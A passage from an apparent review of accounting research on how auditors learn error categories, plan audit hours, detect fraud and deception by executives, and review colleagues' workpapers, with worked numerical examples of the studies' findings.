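| 14 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
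| 28 | 19.2 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| *Average rank correlation with the true order* | *0.54* | *0.18* | *0.48* | *0.25* |

The lesson helped. The true count rises by 21 from the rarest category to the most common. The students' first estimates rose by about 7 for categories they had learned and by less than 3 for the others. Whether the lesson had covered cycles or objectives made no significant difference.

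Even the better estimates were poor, though. The students greatly overestimated the rarest category and underestimated the most common one. A student who puts the three categories in the right order has a rank correlation of 1, and one who swaps two neighbouring categories has a rank correlation of 0.5, so the average of 0.54 is roughly what students would score if they all made one such swap.

Nearly all the benefit was in telling the most common category from the other two. Students barely distinguished 14 appearances from 7, whether or not they had learned the category. This surprised the researchers because Weber's law, a rule from the psychology of perception, holds that people notice differences relative to the size of the amounts compared, so a doubling from 7 to 14 should be as noticeable as one from 14 to 28. The only explanation they could offer was that students paid attention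 to the absolute difference.

After a half-hour lesson, the students did about as well on the categories they had learned as practising auditors with about three years' experience. Nelson and colleagues report that their auditors estimated 12.5, 12.8 and 18.4 for the three objectives and 13.0, 13.8 and 18.9 for the three cycles. The comparison is rough, because the auditors had answered several other questions before giving their estimates. But it suggests that a firm could teach auditors in an afternoon something they may otherwise take years to learn.

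### Explaining the categories afterwards

The last two columns of the table show what happened when students received the explanation after seeing the errors. Their estimates for categories they had not learned improved slightly, but the advantage of the earlier lesson did not shrink significantly.

Category knowledge could help students when they first see an error or when they later count errors by category. A student who reads "billings to legitimate customers were booked twice" and thinks "validity" may store it in memory as a validity error. A student who has stored only the individual errors can later recall that double billing, excess finished goods and fictitious investments all concern validity, and add up how often each appeared. The list should have made this second method easy. Since it helped so little, Bonner and colleagues concluded that the categories matter mainly when people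 first see the errors.

The comparison was uneven, however, because students worked through explanations, up to four rounds of questions and two recall exercises before seeing the errors, but only read a list afterwards. Bonner and colleagues doubted that this explained the result, because the list showed students directly which errors belonged together. They also doubted that students were repeating their first estimates, since the students did other tasks in between. Both explanations still seem plausible. A student who put valuation errors at 15 a few minutes earlier might see little reason to change the answer. Giving another group the full lesson after the errors, and asking them for only one set of estimates, would show whether either explanation is right.

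The experiment suggests that a quick reminder is a poor substitute for teaching auditors the error categories earlier. A firm that gave its planners a sheet listing the errors in each cycle would be giving them much the same reminder as the list in the experiment. But the experiment doesn't show that it is too late to teach the categories to auditors who already have some experience.

### From estimates to audit hours

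Knowing which errors are common is useful to auditors only if they act on it. Bonner and colleagues asked the students to plan the audit of a similar manufacturer. The students had to divide 100 hours of testing among the three cycles, and then another 100 among the three objectives, to find as many errors as possible. Half the students gave their first frequency estimates before planning, and half planned first.

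| Times the category appeared | Estimated first: learned categories | Estimated first: other categories | Planned first: learned categories | Planned first: other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28.4 hours | 31.3 | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| 14 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 30.6 |
| 28 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 35.2 | 31.8 |

If students had divided the hours in proportion to the errors, they would have allotted about 14, 29 and 57 hours to the three categories. Exact proportions are not necessarily best, since some errors take longer to find, but a category with four times as many errors as another should normally get more time. Students who estimated the frequencies before planning gave it more time, especially for categories they had learned. Those who planned first gave the most time to the rarest category.

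The researchers saw no obvious reason for this. Many of these students probably did not realise that frequencies mattered, since the instructions had told them only to remember the errors. That would explain why they divided the hours almost equally, but not why they favoured the rarest category. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, because the averages are within about five hours of an equal split. Chance is very unlikely to explain the effect of task order (p = 0.001).

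Across both orders, the lesson made students' plans follow the true frequencies more closely, though the evidence is weaker than for the estimates (p = 0.032 in a one-sided test). The effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for each student's frequency estimates, as one would expect if the lesson improved the plans by improving students' knowledge of frequencies.

Having to state the frequencies seems to have reminded students to use them. A firm could get the same benefit cheaply by having auditors write on the planning form which categories of error have been most common before they fill in the hours. Bonner and colleagues suggest prompting novices in this way as well as teaching them the categories first. They are cautious about applying the planning results to experienced auditors, who know other things that should affect how they spend their time.

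### Stored by objective, planned by cycle

Auditors who know both groupings can still have trouble using them. In the 1995 experiment, auditors could tell common combinations of cycle and objective from rare ones when the question started from an objective, but not when it started from a cycle. This is odd because both kinds of question cover the same combinations in the grid above.

The sales column contains seven errors: one of cutoff, two of validity and four of valuation. If an error is in sales, the probabilities are therefore:

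*P(cutoff | sales) = 1/7, P(validity | sales) = 2/7, P(valuation | sales) = 4/7*

The inventory column (2, 4 and 8 out of 14) and the investments column (4, 8 and 16 out of 28) give the same three fractions, and so does every row, so the arithmetic is equally hard by row or by column.

An auditor could even have ignored the cycle, because valuation errors make up 28 of all 49 errors, which is also 4/7. The auditors had some idea of these overall frequencies, since their average estimates for the three objectives imply 29% for the rarest and 42% for the most common. Yet when the question began with a cycle, they gave much the same estimate whether the correct answer was 1/7 or 4/7.

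Nelson and colleagues explain the failure by how people search their memories. On this explanation, an auditor's memory is like a filing cabinet with a drawer for each objective and, in each drawer, a folder for each cycle. An auditor can find what share of validity errors are in sales by opening the validity drawer and comparing its folders. To find what share of sales errors concern validity, the auditor has to open every drawer and compare the sales folders. Psychologists call a set of memories that comes to mind together, like the contents of one drawer, a natural sample space.

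People sometimes make the easier comparison by mistake when they need the harder one. Nelson and colleagues cite experiments by Sherman and colleagues (1992) in which people asked to estimate one conditional probability often seemed to give its reverse. In the grid, 4/7 (57%) of sales errors concern valuation, but only 4/28 (14%) of valuation errors are in sales. An auditor who confused the two would answer 14% when the right answer was 57%, and 57% when it was 14%. If about half the auditors did this, the two average answers would be nearly equal, as they were.

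The same confusion would also lead them to spread their audit time evenly across objectives. An auditor planning the sales cycle should compare the 1, 2 and 4 errors in the sales column. If the auditor instead asks what share of each objective's errors are in sales, the answers are 1/7, 2/14 and 4/28, which are equal and so give no reason to favour any objective. The auditors who planned within a cycle divided their time without regard to frequency, but they would probably have done much the same if they had been guessing, so the averages cannot distinguish confusion from guessing.

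Nelson and colleagues checked some other explanations. When told which grouping to use, the auditors sorted the errors by objective and by cycle with similar accuracy (correlations of 0.71 and 0.74), so they understood both groupings about equally well.

The auditors may also have been relying on beliefs they had brought from work. A separate group of 46 auditors from the same training session thought valuation errors were more common in real audits than cutoff or validity errors, and errors in investments were less common than those in sales or inventory. The results for the probability questions did not change when the researchers excluded participants whose questions involved valuation or investments.

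The evidence for the difference between the two forms of question is moderate. With 47 auditors, the one-sided p-value was 0.04 for the probability questions and 0.01 for the planning task.

Unlike in the grid, the cycle matters in real companies. Nelson and colleagues note that validity errors are more common in sales, while completeness errors, such as unrecorded bills, are more common in purchases. An auditor who planned tests using one overall rate for both cycles would test too little for missing entries in purchases and too much in sales.

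One remedy would be to plan audits by objective. Nelson and colleagues doubted this would be worth the cost, because companies' systems and controls differ from cycle to cycle and auditors need to assess them by cycle. They preferred to change how auditors learn, for example by teaching beginners to group errors first by cycle and then by objective within each cycle.

### Do auditors really store errors by objective?

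That advice depends on whether memory works like a filing cabinet. Much of the evidence comes from sorting tasks like the one in the 1995 experiment, where most auditors grouped errors more by objective than by cycle. But people who have time to think about how errors "best go together" may choose a grouping that seems sensible, even if they don't use it to remember errors.

Coyne, Biggs and Rich (2010), in *Priming/Reaction-Time Evidence of the Structure of Auditors' Knowledge of Financial Statement Errors*, used a method that gives participants less time to think. People respond faster to a word just after seeing a related one, such as "nurse" after "doctor", an effect psychologists call priming. If auditors' memory links errors by cycle, seeing one sales error should speed up their response to another, whereas if it links them by objective, seeing an error with the same objective should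 speed up the response.

In the sorting task, both managers and staff grouped errors mainly by objective, as in earlier studies. But the reaction times indicated that managers organised their knowledge mainly by cycle and that staff had no main way of organising theirs.

If the reaction times are the better guide, the mismatch between memory and planning may be a problem mostly for less experienced auditors. Managers, who do much of the planning, would have adapted to the way audits are planned. The auditors in the 1995 experiment were probably not yet managers. However, a sorting task could not have produced their difficulty with questions that started from a cycle, and that difficulty is hard to explain if they had no preferred grouping at all. Giving managers the same questions would help show whether they have the same difficulty.

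Davis (1997), in *Experience and the organization of auditors' knowledge*, reports another pattern in the analytical procedures that auditors perform early in an audit. Inexperienced auditors organised their knowledge by objective, as did managers and partners. Staff and seniors, who fall between these groups in experience, used a mixture in which neither grouping dominated. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Frederick's students, who could not sort errors properly by either grouping, or with the managers' reaction times.

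The studies used different tasks and different people, and auditors may use whichever grouping suits the task. A firm would take a risk by redesigning its training around the claim that experienced auditors store errors by objective. Teaching both groupings is safer, and the 1997 experiment suggests that recruits can learn either one in about half an hour.

### Aids for the planner

A firm can also give planners a tool that does the regrouping for them. Nelson and colleagues suggested aids that would remind auditors of individual errors and then combine the frequencies correctly. A year later, in *Using Decision Aids to Improve Auditors' Conditional Probability Judgments*, Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1996) used the same nine errors to examine which kinds of aid would help experienced auditors.

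Such an aid needs only a simple calculation. Suppose a planner working on sales remembers seeing sales booked early twice, double billing three times and bad debts set too low four times. The aid divides each count by the total of nine and returns 22%, 33% and 44%. The true counts in the grid are 1, 2 and 4, so the planner remembers the frequencies as more alike than they are, and the percentages are too close together as well. But they are in the right order, whereas the auditors in the 1995 experiment did not, on average, get the order right when they planned within a cycle. The planner never has to search memory by objective, because the aid covers one error at a time.

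Firms could supply the error frequencies instead of relying on the planner's memory. But according to Bonner and colleagues, auditors largely ignore such summary figures when they make judgments, and compiling suitable ones for each audit might be too expensive. Auditors can also misuse aids that rely on their own numbers. For example, a planner who is short of time could enter a low number for double billing and get a plan that requires less testing of sales.

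Asking auditors for frequencies instead of probabilities might also help. Kochetova's *Mitigating the dilution effect of non-diagnostic information on auditors' judgments* describes a 2011 study in which auditors' judgments about fraud came closer to the answer from Bayes' rule when they gave frequencies. A planning form might therefore ask, "Out of 100 errors in sales, how many concern validity?" This wording makes clear which group of errors to count within and might prevent some confusion between a probability and its reverse. But it would not help auditors search their memories by cycle if they find that difficult.

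Decision aids also differ in how much people learn from them. *Effects of Stories and Checklist Decision Aids on Knowledge Structure Development* compared stories and traditional checklists about fraud risks. Novices who read the stories came to organise their knowledge more like experts than novices who read the checklists did. In a second experiment, auditors who read stories also made judgments more like experts'. Judgments that match experts' can still be wrong, especially about fraud. But a story may show how several facts are connected, while a checklist usually presents them one by one.

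This matters because auditors use error categories for more than planning hours. Bonner and colleagues point out that an aid that replaces category knowledge would not help with other tasks that require that knowledge. An auditor who finds an unexpected entry during a stock count has to work out what kind of error it might be, and a tool for allocating hours is of little use there.

### Eight minutes of screens and years of work

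In about eight minutes, the students saw roughly as many errors as an auditor might see in five years. This speed let the researchers control exactly what each person knew beforehand and how often each error appeared, which nobody can do in real audits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning a category first can improve what people learn from later errors, but much weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be at work.

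The screens made some things easier than real audits do, partly because the errors came close together. Each screen also stated the error in one clear sentence, so nobody had to find it or decide whether it was an error. The researchers chose these nine errors because experienced auditors agreed most about which categories they belonged to. Many real errors are harder to categorize. If a company records a sale to a distributor who may return the goods, one auditor might call it a validity error and another a valuation error.

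In other ways, the screens were harder to learn from. A sentence that disappears after ten seconds is less memorable than an error that kept the team at a client's office until midnight. Real errors also come with details, such as the client, the clerk and the argument over the correction. Bonner and colleagues note that these details make individual errors easier to tell apart in memory, but may make people less likely to group them. If so, knowing the categories in advance could matter more at work than it did in the laboratory.

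The students also practised on the same nine errors that they later counted. Auditors have to classify errors that no lesson covered, and the experiment did not test this skill. A firm could test it by teaching the categories to a random half of its recruits before their first audits. Two years later, it could ask all the recruits to sort unfamiliar errors and estimate how often they had met each kind, then check the estimates against the workpapers from their audits.

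## Detecting fraud, which most auditors rarely meet

An auditor may come across dozens of errors in the first few years of work, enough to learn something about the common kinds. Auditors get far less practice with fraud because it is rare, the people who commit it try to hide it, and an auditor who misses a case may never find out.

Researchers usually cite a 1989 survey of audit partners by Loebbecke, Eining and Willingham to show that even partners meet few material frauds in a career. This limits what auditors can learn from experience, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one audit in 200 involves a material fraud, and an auditor works on five audits a year for 24 years. The auditor has a 55% chance of never working on an audit involving one. If audit teams recognise only 40% of the frauds they encounter, the auditor has a 79% chance of never seeing a team recognise one. Even if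 one audit in 50 involved a fraud, at that recognition rate the auditor would see an average of about one recognised in 24 years.

### Who finds fraud first

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about their cases. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for. External auditors were the first to detect only 2% of these frauds, although 83% of the victim organisations had their financial statements audited. Tips exposed 43%, and more than half of those tips came from employees.

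The 2% figure makes auditors look worse than they are. Nine in ten cases involved theft or misuse of assets, and half of the frauds cost $104,000 or less, which would be immaterial at many companies. Financial statement fraud, which matters most to auditors, occurred in only 6% of cases. But its median loss was $1 million, and it typically went undetected for 24 months, long enough to span at least one annual audit.

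In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The companies' own boards and managers revealed about a third of them. Of the other 152, auditors revealed 10.5% (16 cases), employees 17%, journalists 13% and industry regulators 13%.

Neither figure is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many frauds the auditors had a chance to find. Dyck and colleagues built their sample from investors' lawsuits, so it leaves out frauds that are still hidden and those that auditors caught early. If an auditor discovers invented sales in February and the company removes them before publishing its accounts, investors have no reason to sue.

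### Preparers who expect an audit

Someone who invents a sale can also invent the order, invoice and shipping document to support it, so an auditor who matches recorded sales to shipping documents may miss the fraud. The same check will catch a clerk who types an extra zero, because the clerk does not change the documents to match. In ACFE's cases, 39% of the frauds involved fake physical documents, 33% involved altered ones, and only 11% involved no concealment.

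Preparers can also influence where auditors look. *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings* (Luippold, 2009) examines two "baiting tactics": statements that divert the auditor's attention, and distracting errors elsewhere in the accounts. The magazine CFO reports that auditors in the study were less likely to find manipulated earnings when management directed them away from the affected area. It also describes how staff at Crazy Eddie, an American electronics chain, kept auditors busy in the 1980s with small talk and invitations to lunch.

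Knowing which misstatements are common helps auditors less with fraud than with error. A sales director who knows what the auditors test first can choose a different misstatement, whereas clerks don't double-bill more often when auditors are busy testing for sales booked early.

### Four real frauds and 24 partners

Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001), in *Detecting Deception*, asked 24 partners in international audit firms to review four cases. Each described a real company that had committed financial fraud, but the partners did not know this. Many missed the fraud, but a few consistently found it. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* that fewer than half of the partners found the fraud in this study and in a related one from 1995.

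The successful partners could not have learned much from frauds at work, since an individual auditor seldom detects one. Johnson and colleagues think the partners used rules of thumb from everyday life, where people have plenty of experience with deception. The rules are a version of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means explaining people's actions by asking what they want and how they could get it. When these partners noticed an inconsistency in the accounts, they interpreted it in light of management's goals and possible actions.

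Suppose the appliance maker's inventory has grown by 30% while its sales have stayed flat. An auditor looking for errors would think of a miscount or obsolete stock, while one thinking about the manager would ask who gains from a high inventory figure. Perhaps the bank can recall its loan if profit falls below $15 million, and the draft accounts show $15.2 million. Overstating year-end stock raises profit by lowering the recorded cost of sales. The easiest place to add imaginary goods is a warehouse the auditors do not plan to visit, so the auditor has a reason to count the stock there.

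Many partners failed even though everyone has met liars. Johnson and colleagues attribute the failures to faults in the accounting knowledge that auditors need to apply these rules to financial statements. Suppose, for example, that a builder has spent $4 million on a $10 million contract. If it expects the whole job to cost $8 million, the job is half finished, so the builder records $5 million of revenue and $1 million of profit. If managers cut the expected total to $6.4 million, the job becomes 62.5% finished and the profit rises to $2.25 million. They can do this without forging any documents. An auditor who knows that managers want more profit, but not that they can raise it by lowering this estimate, will not know to check the estimate.

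The researchers tested their account with a computer model that used the same rules of thumb. The model detected the frauds in all four cases. They then gave it faults based on the mistakes each partner had made, and the faulty versions reproduced 84 of the 96 judgments. This result gives their account only limited support, because the faults came from the same judgments that the model was supposed to explain. It shows that gaps in accounting knowledge could have produced these failures, but other causes might also have fitted the judgments.

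All four companies had committed fraud, so a partner who suspected every company would have judged every case correctly. Luck is a smaller problem, because if every partner had the same 40% chance of being right on each case, 24 partners would produce fewer than one perfect record on average.

### Management's version of the accounts

To find a fraud, an auditor may first have to recognize that management's description of the business is misleading. Jamal, Johnson and Berryman (1995), in *Detecting Framing Effects in Financial Statements*, separate detecting the "frame" that management has built to mask the fraud from detecting the fraud itself. They examined two ways of detecting a frame, both proposed by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. One is to look at the same data in several forms that suggest different interpretations, and the other is to follow a fixed procedure for transforming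 the data.

Choosing a useful second figure to check the first against takes accounting knowledge. Suppose a company spends $3 million on repairs but records it as a purchase of machinery, to be written off over ten years. This raises the year's profit before tax by $2.7 million. An auditor might compare profit with operating cash flow, but that also looks $3 million better because the company has classed the spending as investment, so the comparison seems to support the higher profit. Cash flow after investment is unchanged, so an auditor who checks it can see that the improvement comes only from how the company classified the spending.

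### Prompting auditors to think about motives

If some partners succeed by thinking about management's goals, firms might be able to teach others to do the same. Simon (2008), in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, prompted some auditors to link warning signs and the results of analytical procedures to what the client's managers wanted. These auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks (the ways management was most likely to be committing fraud) than unprompted auditors did. A higher proportion of the risks they listed were also relevant, so they were not just writing longer lists.

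Experienced partners can also prompt their teams in the "brainstorming" meetings where auditors discuss where and how a client might commit fraud. *An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming* describes a field experiment that gave partners guidance on leading these meetings. Afterwards, teams showed more scepticism, talked more about how management might carry out a fraud and identified more fraud risks, including new ones. Because the experiment took place in working firms, it gives some reason to think such prompts are practical. Finding more risks helps only if it leads to better tests. The guidance was also associated with some differences in how teams responded to the risks, including how often they changed the type of testing rather than the amount.

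Many auditors seem to have trouble matching their tests to the risks. Emory Business' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes an experiment in which few seniors tried to tailor their procedures or samples to a client's specific risks. The seniors worked alone, while on a real audit they could have asked a manager or partner which test to run. Still, specialists working outside their own industry had similar difficulty in Hammersley's 2006 experiment. They sensed danger but suggested tests that missed the seeded misstatement.

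Auditors who have found frauds have useful advice about tests. For *Effective methods for detecting fraudulent financial reporting*, Kassem and Omoteso (2023) interviewed 24 experienced auditors and collected 58 methods that had worked for them, including confirmations, inspecting particular documents and following up tip-offs from suppliers. A firm could teach these methods to people who have never met a fraud. But the interviews covered successes, and auditors who missed frauds may have used many of the same methods.

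### Listening to chief executives

Auditors also question managers, so it would help them to be able to tell when someone is lying, but people in general are bad at this. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) report that, across hundreds of studies, people correctly judge whether someone is lying 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly judge 61% of true statements, which implies that they detect about 47% of lies if lies and true statements are equally common.

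Hobson and colleagues tested 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience, most of them current or retired partners or directors. Each read, and in some cases also heard, excerpts from four conference calls in which chief executives answered analysts' questions about their companies' results. The excerpts came from ten real companies. Five later corrected their accounts because of fraud, or faced a regulator's investigation or an investors' lawsuit after correcting them. The auditors knew that about half the companies in the pool were frauds.

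A random half of the auditors also received a short instruction. It explained that people feel uncomfortable when they say something they know is untrue, and that signs of this discomfort had helped detect deception in these calls. It did not explain how to recognise the discomfort.

| Correct judgments | Fraud companies | Clean companies |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 43% | 83% |
| With instruction | 70% | 72% |

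Without the instruction, the auditors were good at recognising clean companies but no better than chance at recognising frauds. Hobson and colleagues believe that the auditors had learned over years of practice to overlook signs of fraud, and that the instruction made the signs harder to dismiss.

A simpler possibility is that the instruction made auditors more willing to call any company a fraud. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to give one answer. Let *H* be the share of fraud companies that auditors call frauds, *F* the share of clean companies that they call frauds, and *z* the function that converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve:

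*discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*reluctance to say "fraud": c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]*

Without the instruction, *H* is 43% and *F* is 17%, so discrimination (*d′*) is 0.78 and reluctance (*c*) is 0.57. With it, *H* is 70% and *F* is 28%, so *d′* is 1.11 and *c* is 0.03, which is almost no reluctance. Each percentage rests on only about 30 judgments, so the rise in discrimination could easily be due to chance, though the fall in reluctance is less likely to be.

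The passages the auditors marked as suspicious are better evidence that they also became more discerning. Hobson and colleagues checked which sentences concerned the topic of the actual fraud. For companies that had committed fraud, instructed auditors marked 32% of those sentences, while the other auditors marked 21%. Both groups marked about 15% or 16% of the remaining sentences. If the instructed auditors had only become more suspicious, they should have marked more of those as well.

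However, the choice of calls made the instruction more likely to help. The researchers had already used software to measure signs of discomfort in the executives' voices, and they picked eight of the ten calls because the fraud companies scored much higher than the clean ones. The instructed auditors were therefore listening for signs that were mostly present, whereas some dishonest executives may sound comfortable.

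Outside the experiment, far fewer than half of companies commit fraud. The table below applies the same accuracy to 1,000 companies, assuming ten commit fraud.

| Among 1,000 companies | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors suspect | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Clean companies that auditors suspect | 168 | 277 |
| Chance that a suspected company is a fraud | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The instruction would lead to 2.7 more detected frauds and 109 more false alarms, or about 40 false alarms for each extra fraud. That may be worthwhile if a suspicion leads only to an extra hour of testing, but not if it means accusing the chief executive.

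### Who benefits from training

Experience seems to matter for whether such a prompt works. Hobson and colleagues gave the same instruction to auditing students who had done internships. The students recognised 47% of the fraud companies with the instruction and 50% without it. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, said in a University of Illinois news release that "you need experience and ability for the prompt to work". But the students were in a separate experiment and were younger, so the difference may not be due to what auditors learn at work. Hobson and colleagues cite research showing that people perceive emotions best between the ages of 40 and 60.

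Hobson and colleagues describe some other studies in which experience did not help. Lee and Welker had business students play audit clients in interviews. In their 2007 study, senior accountants were poor at detecting deception, and training did not improve their accuracy. In their 2008 study, experienced and inexperienced auditors paid attention to different cues, but neither group did better than chance. However, a student who lies at a researcher's request has little to fear and may show fewer signs of discomfort than a chief executive hiding a fraud. The auditors also had no real accounts to compare with the students' answers.

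Forensic accountants and other fraud specialists might show what auditors could learn with more practice. Companies often call them in after someone has raised a suspicion, so a larger share of their cases are real frauds. Their investigations are also more likely than an ordinary audit to establish what happened, which gives them feedback that auditors lack.

Comparisons between auditors and forensic specialists are hard to interpret. Enget gave 40 auditors and 10 forensic specialists one case with financial statement fraud and one without. The case without fraud, which the earlier experiment with partners lacked, can show whether someone suspects fraud in every case. But there were so few specialists that, if they recognised 70% of frauds and auditors 45%, a simple comparison of groups this size would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten.

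Specialists may also have been more suspicious before they chose the work. Chui (2010) approached this problem in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets* by comparing mindsets instead of professions. Such an experiment can test whether thinking like a specialist helps, but adopting that mindset does not give someone a specialist's memory of past cases.

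### What suspicion costs auditors

Perhaps auditors know enough to find more frauds but have too little reason to look. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who revealed a client's fraud lost that client the same year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud somebody else revealed and 5% of auditors of large companies in general. Only about 16 auditors had revealed a fraud, and some may have resigned because they no longer trusted the client. Even so, a partner could reasonably expect to lose business by revealing a fraud.

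Scepticism can also count against auditors within their own firms. Hobson and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Brazel and others in which auditors who sceptically investigated fraud risks received lower performance evaluations. They also cite findings that auditors collect less evidence to avoid unpleasant meetings with managers, and that auditors become more reluctant to be sceptical as they gain experience. Some auditors may not see finding fraud as their role. The Journal of Accountancy mentions a 2001 study in which 71% of investors but only 41% of auditors said auditors should be "public watchdogs".

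The best evidence that motivation matters comes from a new American standard that gave auditors more responsibility for fraud in October 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors' share of revealed frauds then rose from 6% to 24%. Auditors' knowledge of fraud probably did not grow enough in so short a time to explain the rise. But the share is based on few cases, and it can also rise because other people reveal fewer frauds. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had also just collapsed, and Congress had passed a major reform of corporate reporting, so the standard may not be the only cause.

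Incentives cannot fully explain poor fraud detection, because auditors also do badly in experiments where they have no client to lose. The partners who reviewed the four real frauds were free to say what they thought. They may have brought cautious habits from work, as Hobson and colleagues would expect, but the mistakes the researchers built into their computer model were accounting mistakes. The seniors who could not tailor their tests to a client's specific risks had a similar problem.

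Making auditors feel more responsible is therefore unlikely to be enough. *Understanding Auditors' Sense of Responsibility for Detecting Fraud Within Organizations* reports an experiment with 878 internal and external auditors. Those the researchers held accountable felt more responsible for detecting fraud than those who were anonymous. An auditor who feels responsible may spend longer on the builder's accounts, but will not find the false estimate without knowing how it affects profit.

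The two explanations also overlap, because auditors learn from experience how suspicious to be. An auditor who questions a manager usually gets an innocent explanation, an awkward conversation and a larger bill for hours. An auditor who wrongly trusts a manager usually gets no feedback. If only one suspicion in 40 is correct, as in the calculation above, even a good auditor will learn that suspicion is nearly always mistaken. That is true, but it doesn't account for the cost of the one real fraud.

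Firms could change part of this without waiting for more frauds. They could have auditors review a mix of files from old frauds and clean companies, then explain each answer, since explanatory feedback worked well for ratio analysis. When a senior raises a suspicion on a real audit, the firm could judge that suspicion by the evidence available at the time, regardless of what further testing finds.

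## Reviewing colleagues' work and learning on the job

An audit senior records in the workpapers why they do or don't suspect fraud, and a superior then reviews those reasons. Such reviews take up much of an experienced auditor's week, and Bamber and Ramsay, in *Workpaper Reviews*, estimate that they take more than half of managers' time. Firms use them to catch the audit team's mistakes and to teach the people who made them.

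### Who catches which mistakes

Researchers measure how well review works by seeding errors in a set of workpapers and counting how many a reviewer finds. These errors represent mistakes in the audit work, so they do not always mean the accounts are wrong. Conceptual errors take much more judgment to recognise than mechanical ones.

Suppose an auditor tests 60 of a company's 6,000 invoices and finds that they overstate sales by $3,000. If the other invoices are similar, the total overstatement is about $300,000. An auditor who puts the total at $30,000 has made a mechanical error, while one who corrects the $3,000 without considering the other 5,940 invoices has made a conceptual error.

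In a 1994 experiment by Ramsay, managers were better than seniors at finding conceptual errors, but seniors were better at finding mechanical ones. *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (Harding and Trotman, 1999) found the same pattern one rank lower, between seniors and staff. Both experiments compared different people at each rank, so they cannot show that individual auditors get worse at spotting mechanical errors as they are promoted.

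Harding (2010), in *Understanding the structure of audit workpaper error knowledge*, found that managers, seniors and staff organise their knowledge of workpaper errors differently. These differences were related to how well they found conceptual errors, but not to how well they found mechanical ones. Knowledge therefore seems to explain performance only on conceptual errors. Junior auditors may do well on mechanical errors because they have recently done the same calculations, or because they think checking sums is their job.

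Harding and Trotman also pooled the results of two reviewers at a time. A staff auditor and a senior together did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. Some arithmetic shows why. If one reviewer finds a share *a* of the errors of some kind and another independently finds a share *b*, then:

*share that at least one of them finds = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)*

As an example with invented rates, suppose staff find 60% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual ones, seniors find 30% of mechanical errors and 60% of conceptual ones, and the file contains equal numbers of each.

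| Reviewers | Mechanical errors found | Conceptual errors found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staff auditors | 84% | 51% | 67.5% |
| Two seniors | 51% | 84% | 67.5% |
| One of each | 72% | 72% | 72% |

A second staff auditor mostly finds mechanical errors that the first has already caught. Any second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors.

Having each rank look only for the errors it finds best, as professional guidance advised in the 1990s, would lower the share found from 72% to 60% at the rates above, because only one person would be looking for each error. Specialising would have to raise both reviewers' detection rates from 60% to 72% to make up for this.

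In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay (1997) had 35 managers and 39 seniors review a realistic set of workpapers. Half looked for all kinds of error, and half looked only for the kind assigned to their rank. The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate. Perhaps this is because reviewers can't always tell at first what kind of error they are looking at. A total that looks wrong, for example, may be the first sign that somebody misunderstood the test.

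### How much review misses

Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, note that reviewers in these experiments rarely find more than half of the seeded errors, even when the task is highly simplified. Reviewers in practice may find a larger share, because they can phone the preparer and several people usually review each file. But real files are longer and reviewers have other clients waiting, which may lower the share they find. Review also prevents some errors, because auditors do better work when they expect someone to check it, and detection rates don't measure this benefit.

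Reviewers do better when they know the industry. In a 2002 experiment, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch tested industry specialists on workpapers seeded with errors. Gold and colleagues report that specialist reviewers detected 75% of the errors common in their industry. They also cite the experiment as showing a detection rate below 50% in fairly realistic conditions, and conclude that effective review seems to require industry knowledge. This fits Hammersley's finding that specialists lose their advantage outside their own industry.

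The 75% figure is for common errors, which specialists are most likely to know already. It is weak evidence of how they would do with an error that is new to their industry, such as the lease errors that followed Singapore's 2019 change of standard.

### Overconfident reviewers and partners

A partner cannot recheck a whole file and has to guess what other reviewers have already caught. In *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008) asked partners to predict whether managers or seniors would detect particular errors, then compared the predictions with what the two groups had found in workpapers seeded with errors.

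The partners significantly overestimated their subordinates' ability to detect errors. They predicted managers' performance better than seniors', and were more accurate about mechanical errors than conceptual ones. But their predictions were no more accurate for the more frequent and important errors.

Suppose a file contains ten errors and earlier reviewers have caught five, but the partner believes they have caught eight. After finding two more, the partner might reasonably stop looking, with three errors still in the file.

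Asking reviewers how sure they are may not help. A well-calibrated reviewer who is 90% sure is right nine times out of ten. In *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005), reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about workpaper errors, and seniors were no better calibrated than staff.

Preparers also tailor their workpapers to the reviewer's preferences. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) reports strong evidence of this, and weaker evidence that auditors notice when their own subordinates do it. For example, a manager known to care about neat cross-references may receive workpapers that are neatly cross-referenced but poorly argued.

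### What a review note can teach

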